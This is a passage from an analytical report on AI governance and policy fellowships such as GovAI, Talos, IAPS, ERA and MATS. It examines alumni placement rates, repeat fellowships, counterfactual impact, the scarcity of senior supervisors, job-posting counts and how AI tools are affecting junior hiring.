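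Placements inside government are also the hardest to arrange. Most of Talos's money has come from a single American funder, and some European institutions can't or won't accept staff funded this way, according to Talos Network's *Support Talos AI policy placements*. In late 2025 Talos was trying to raise €200,000 from other donors for government placements, enough for ten junior fellows at €20,000 each for six months.

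## What happens after the fellowship

A fellow who is suited to the work still needs to find someone to fund it. GovAI and Talos publish the share of their alumni who do, while IAPS and ERA list only alumni's names and employers.

GovAI reports that about 60% of its alumni hold a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Most of the rest are in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, including other kinds of AI safety work. Talos Network reports 70%, or 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, but it counts any role that contributes directly to AI policy and safety, with no time limit for finding one. The two percentages therefore don't show which programme places people better. Talos also doesn't say whether it counts placements it is paying for.

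Talos adds that a survey ranked it second in the world as a source of AI policy talent. The survey, 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), drew on 38 leaders of AI safety organisations. Talos came second, after BlueDot's courses, in a list of programmes the leaders suggested for gaining skills. The ranking reflects a good reputation, but 80,000 Hours didn't publish a count of where the organisations' employees had come from.

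IAPS describes what all twelve of its 2024 fellows did next. Five had new jobs soon afterwards, three of them at The Future Society, and a sixth had a job waiting after a master's degree. Tao Burga combined several part-time and project roles. Four others mainly returned to existing work or studies, such as a job at the US cybersecurity agency, and one was still planning to look for a role in UK AI policy. The placement rate for this cohort could be from 50% to over 90%, depending on whether people who never needed a new job were counted as placed.

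ERA lists the employers of 27 of its more than 200 fellows, including four who went to GovAI. The list shows that ERA fellows can get good jobs in the field, but not how often they do.

Placement rates are also a poor measure of how well a fit test works. If a fellow learns in three months that they dislike policy research and chooses another career, the test has succeeded, but the placement rate falls. About 40% of GovAI's alumni have no longer-term job in AI governance after a year. The published figure doesn't separate those who decided against the field from those who wanted a job in it and couldn't get one, and an undecided applicant would want to know the size of each group.

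### Fellows who do another fellowship

Chris Clay compiled the widest dataset on former fellows, using 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine AI safety and governance programmes. Of these fellows, 11.1% later did another fellowship.

| Programme | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
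| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Clay thought the repeat rate was inefficient. On this view, fellows who can't find a job take another stipend while they wait, and each fills a place that a newcomer could have had. Others who discussed the data compared repeat fellows to students who do several internships before they graduate. Some people may need six months to change careers rather than three.

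In the table, ERA fellows were about twice as likely to do another fellowship afterwards as before, and the reverse was true of MATS fellows, so some people seem to be moving from a more junior programme to a more senior one. This could mean that they are progressing, or that employers have come to expect two fellowships where one used to be enough. To find out which, someone would have to ask repeat fellows whether they had applied for jobs first.

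Someone who already has a strong paper and an enthusiastic mentor will learn little more about their fit from a second programme, and should probably apply for jobs.

The percentages are rough. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between ERA and GovAI about one time in 20. Some of the profiles belong to current fellows, who haven't finished yet, so the true repeat rate is probably higher.

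Clay also estimated that about 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety. Clay made this estimate quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and personal judgment to decide which jobs counted. The profiles cover perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention an AI safety fellowship on LinkedIn. If Clay found 40% of alumni, and only half of the others still work in the field, the overall share would be 62%. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of the published evidence from spring 2026, also gives several reasons why the true share may be below 80%.

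### What would have happened anyway

None of these figures measures a counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened to the fellows and what would have happened without the fellowship. Suppose 60 of 100 fellows work in AI governance a year later, a placement rate of 60%. If 45 of them would have got there anyway, the programme added 15 people, but if only 10 would have, it added 50.

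Many fellows would probably have found work in AI governance without a fellowship. GovAI accepts about one applicant in 200 and looks for the same qualities as employers. Several of the 2024 IAPS fellows were already working in the field, and one had co-founded BlueDot. Talos says its placements greatly improve a fellow's chances of getting an important policy job, but it gives them to its top fellows, who would have had better chances than the other fellows even without a placement.

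A fellowship can also change who gets a job without changing how many people the field employs. One reader of Talos's funding appeal asked whether its fellows do more to reduce risk than the people employers would otherwise have hired. Talos doesn't list this among its uncertainties. The question matters more to donors than to applicants, who benefit from getting the job either way.

A programme could measure its effect by choosing by lottery among the finalists it finds hardest to separate, then following both those it accepts and those it rejects. This would lower the quality of the cohort only slightly, since the final choices are partly guesswork. But the programme would have to follow about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 60% and 45%. According to GovAI's *Talent Program Manager*, a job advertisement from autumn 2026, GovAI now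 runs two cohorts a year of 60 to 70 fellows, so even the largest governance programme would need more than a year. GovAI wants the person it hires to test whether new routes into the field work better than the alternatives, and those tests could eventually produce evidence of this kind.

### The shortage of senior people

In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom AI safety organisations wanted to hire. Most of the interviews concerned technical work, and the write-up summarises impressions rather than counting answers. Its account of hiring still explains a lot about how employers value fellowships.

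Experienced researchers are scarce, and each can supervise only a few juniors well. An organisation may therefore have money for five more juniors but nobody to supervise them, so it hires only people who need little supervision. Because a bad hire uses up scarce senior time, employers trust direct experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgment they know, more than interviews, credentials or even publications.

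A field's absorptive capacity is the number of new people it can hire and supervise well in a given period. Suppose a field has 100 senior people who can each supervise two juniors, and a junior needs two years of supervision before they can work alone. The field can then take on 100 juniors a year. If fellowships produce 300 graduates a year who need this supervision, two-thirds will not get it, and doubling the number of fellowships will only lower their odds. It may even reduce the number of jobs, because the fellowship mentors come from the same 100 people.

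Fellowships help by giving mentors three months to form an opinion of the fellow that employers will trust. Some employers in the MATS interviews wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation covering independence, speed, communication and similar qualities, because ordinary academic references are positive about everyone. Fellows can already ask their mentors for a similar evaluation.

However, employers often found three months too short to make the distinction they care about most, between researchers who can work independently and those who do well only under close supervision. A fellow who meets a mentor every week and has a research manager keeping the project on schedule has little chance to show how they work without that support. The extensions at IAPS, Pivotal and ERA may therefore be more valuable as a test of independence than for the extra output, particularly if the mentor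 steps back.

Some organisations instead wanted a work trial of only four weeks. They thought this would let them assess four to five times as many candidates, though with less research from each. Only three such trials fit into twelve weeks, so they must also expect to spend less effort on each candidate. A short trial in the employer's own office can show whether someone fits that particular job, but not whether they will find a good research question on their own six months later.

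For governance, the interviewees put more weight on experience of government. Many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how officials make policy, and much of this is hard to learn from reading. MATS Research therefore recommends placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks that are working on a live policy question, and considers this far more valuable than a policy project in isolation. This is a serious criticism of the standard research fellowship, but it rests on only a few interviews.

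Other employers give a similar account. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, which covered policy and communications as well as technical research, found that organizations struggled most to hire people who could lead work independently. Several leaders who answered 80,000 Hours were more encouraging, saying that outside technical research, one to three years of relevant experience plus a course or fellowship could be enough. Both accounts can be true if people learn to work independently in their earlier jobs. A civil servant may need only the knowledge of AI that a fellowship provides, while a new graduate with the same fellowship may still seem to need supervision.

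More senior people would raise absorptive capacity. GovAI is considering a programme for senior visitors, and Talos planned to launch one in 2026 for people with at least ten years' experience. But supervision isn't the only limit, since some large organisations in the MATS interviews could have trained more people but couldn't get the posts approved. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a career review, instead attributes slow growth to a lack of senior managers and operations leaders.

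### How many jobs there are

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work. Its author, who was new to the field, guessed that these fellowships produce graduates in the mid-hundreds each year, and found almost no public information on how many people governance organisations want to hire. The review relies heavily on material from MATS, so it is not independent support for the MATS interviews.

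*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, by the same author, covers AI safety and security jobs listed on the 80,000 Hours board from March 2023 to March 2026. The board tagged 890 of them as policy jobs, of which 118 had a leadership title such as director or head. The other 772 amount to about 257 a year. Only 414 postings, about 138 a year, called for both policy and research skills, the combination a research fellowship develops.

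If "mid-hundreds" means 500 graduates, there was about one non-leadership policy posting for every two of them. Many of these jobs would have been too senior for a new fellow, and people who had never done a fellowship could apply too. Some required a particular citizenship or a move to Washington or Brussels. But employers fill many jobs without advertising on this board, one posting can cover several hires, and some fellows already have a job to return to. The average also doesn't show growth over time. Figures in the analysis imply that the board listed about 83 AI safety jobs of all kinds a month before June 2024 and about 115 a month after that.

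So the count suggests strong competition, but fellows can't work out their odds from it. If GovAI's 60% applied to all 500 graduates, 300 a year would find longer-term governance jobs, which is more than the number of suitable postings. It's plausible that many of them find unadvertised work, or that other programmes place a smaller share of their graduates than GovAI does.

Individual vacancies attract many applicants. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders and recruiters. One organisation received 670 applications for a single job in special projects. Another employer regularly saw at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready to advance. Yet some posts stayed empty for months, and some employers preferred this to risking a bad hire. One senior applicant went through eight stages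 over eight months for a job managing a small team. A fellow whose stipend ends in week twelve can't easily wait that long, which may be why some fellows in Clay's data took a second fellowship.

Few of GovAI's fellows could have stayed on there. By its own count, GovAI hosted 81 fellows in 2025 and took on 11 new Research Scholars, who get one-year visiting positions. It also gave longer-term posts to three former scholars. Even if every new scholar had come from that year's fellowships, about one fellow in seven would have got a place.

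GovAI doesn't intend to employ most of its fellows. Part of its mission is to supply people to governments, companies and other organisations that lack expertise. Its 2025 fellows have gone to the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several think tanks. Employers across the field also ask GovAI to recommend candidates, so a fellow who impresses its staff may hear about jobs that others don't. This is a fair answer to the complaint that GovAI trains people it won't hire, although those other employers need supervisors too.

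In a May 2023 comment on *AI strategy career pipeline*, Peter Wildeford of the research organisation Rethink Priorities already thought that what people do after a fellowship was a bigger bottleneck, and he was more excited about creating permanent jobs than running fellowships. GovAI's *Open positions*, from late 2026, similarly describes more important work than there are organisations to do it, and more funding for ambitious projects than ever before. GovAI is offering one-year salaries to people who want to start new organisations. This could create jobs for later fellows, although a new organisation needs experienced people before it can train anyone.

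### Why some places stay empty

At least a few governance fellowships accepted fewer people than they had room for, despite receiving plenty of applications. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that they may have struggled to find applicants who met their basic requirements. If so, given how low their acceptance rates are, either most applications are very weak or the requirements are very demanding.

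Poor selection could produce the same result. Programmes that receive thousands of applications can spend only a short time on each and may miss people who would have met the standard. GovAI has the same difficulty when it recruits its own staff. According to its *Hiring Manager* advertisement, it doesn't have enough capacity to assess the growing number of applications.

If a weak fellow takes as much of a mentor's time as a strong one, a programme short of mentors may reasonably leave a place unfilled. Doing so can also protect its reputation, because employers will pay less attention to its recommendations if some of its fellows perform badly.

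But this caution makes less sense for a fellowship than for a permanent job. The appointment ends automatically after about three months, and the purpose of a fit test is to find out whether an uncertain candidate can do the work. A programme that admits only people it is sure about will have fewer failures but learn less about whom it should have admitted. If a suitable mentor is available, the place should usually go to the best remaining applicant.

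### AI tools and junior jobs

AI systems now do much of the work that junior policy staff traditionally did. *The Bottom Rung*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, gives the example of a first-year analyst who summarises documents and drafts memos. GovAI researchers helped run a randomised trial on legal work, which is close to some policy research. In the trial, AI tools raised productivity by 34 to 140% on most of the tasks tested.

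Employers could respond to AI by hiring fewer juniors, or by hiring the same number and expecting more from them. The evidence from the wider economy is mixed. *The Bottom Rung* cites American payroll data in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in those occupations did not fall. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that entry-level job postings in the United States fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while senior postings rose by 14.7%. In the survey behind *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), 63% of firms expected AI to have no effect on their entry-level hiring over the next two years, 31.3% expected it to reduce that hiring, and 5.5% expected it to increase it.

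Other researchers doubt that AI is the main cause. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that junior and senior postings in highly exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. A general hiring slowdown hurts people looking for a first job more than people who already have one, so young workers can fare worse even if employers aren't replacing them with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found little effect on total employment in Denmark and the United States, but signs of slower junior hiring at British firms highly exposed to AI.

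None of these studies covers AI governance organisations, whose hiring depends heavily on donors and government budgets. The closest evidence again comes from MATS Research. Organisations it interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with good research judgment who could direct AI systems and work well with others. Experienced engineers already got more from AI tools than juniors did, because they noticed when the output was badly designed.

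If policy work changes in the same way, a tidy literature review will do little for a fellow's job prospects. A fellow would do better to choose a project that requires interviewing officials or deciding which conflicting sources to believe, and to ask their mentor to judge those decisions as well as the finished text.
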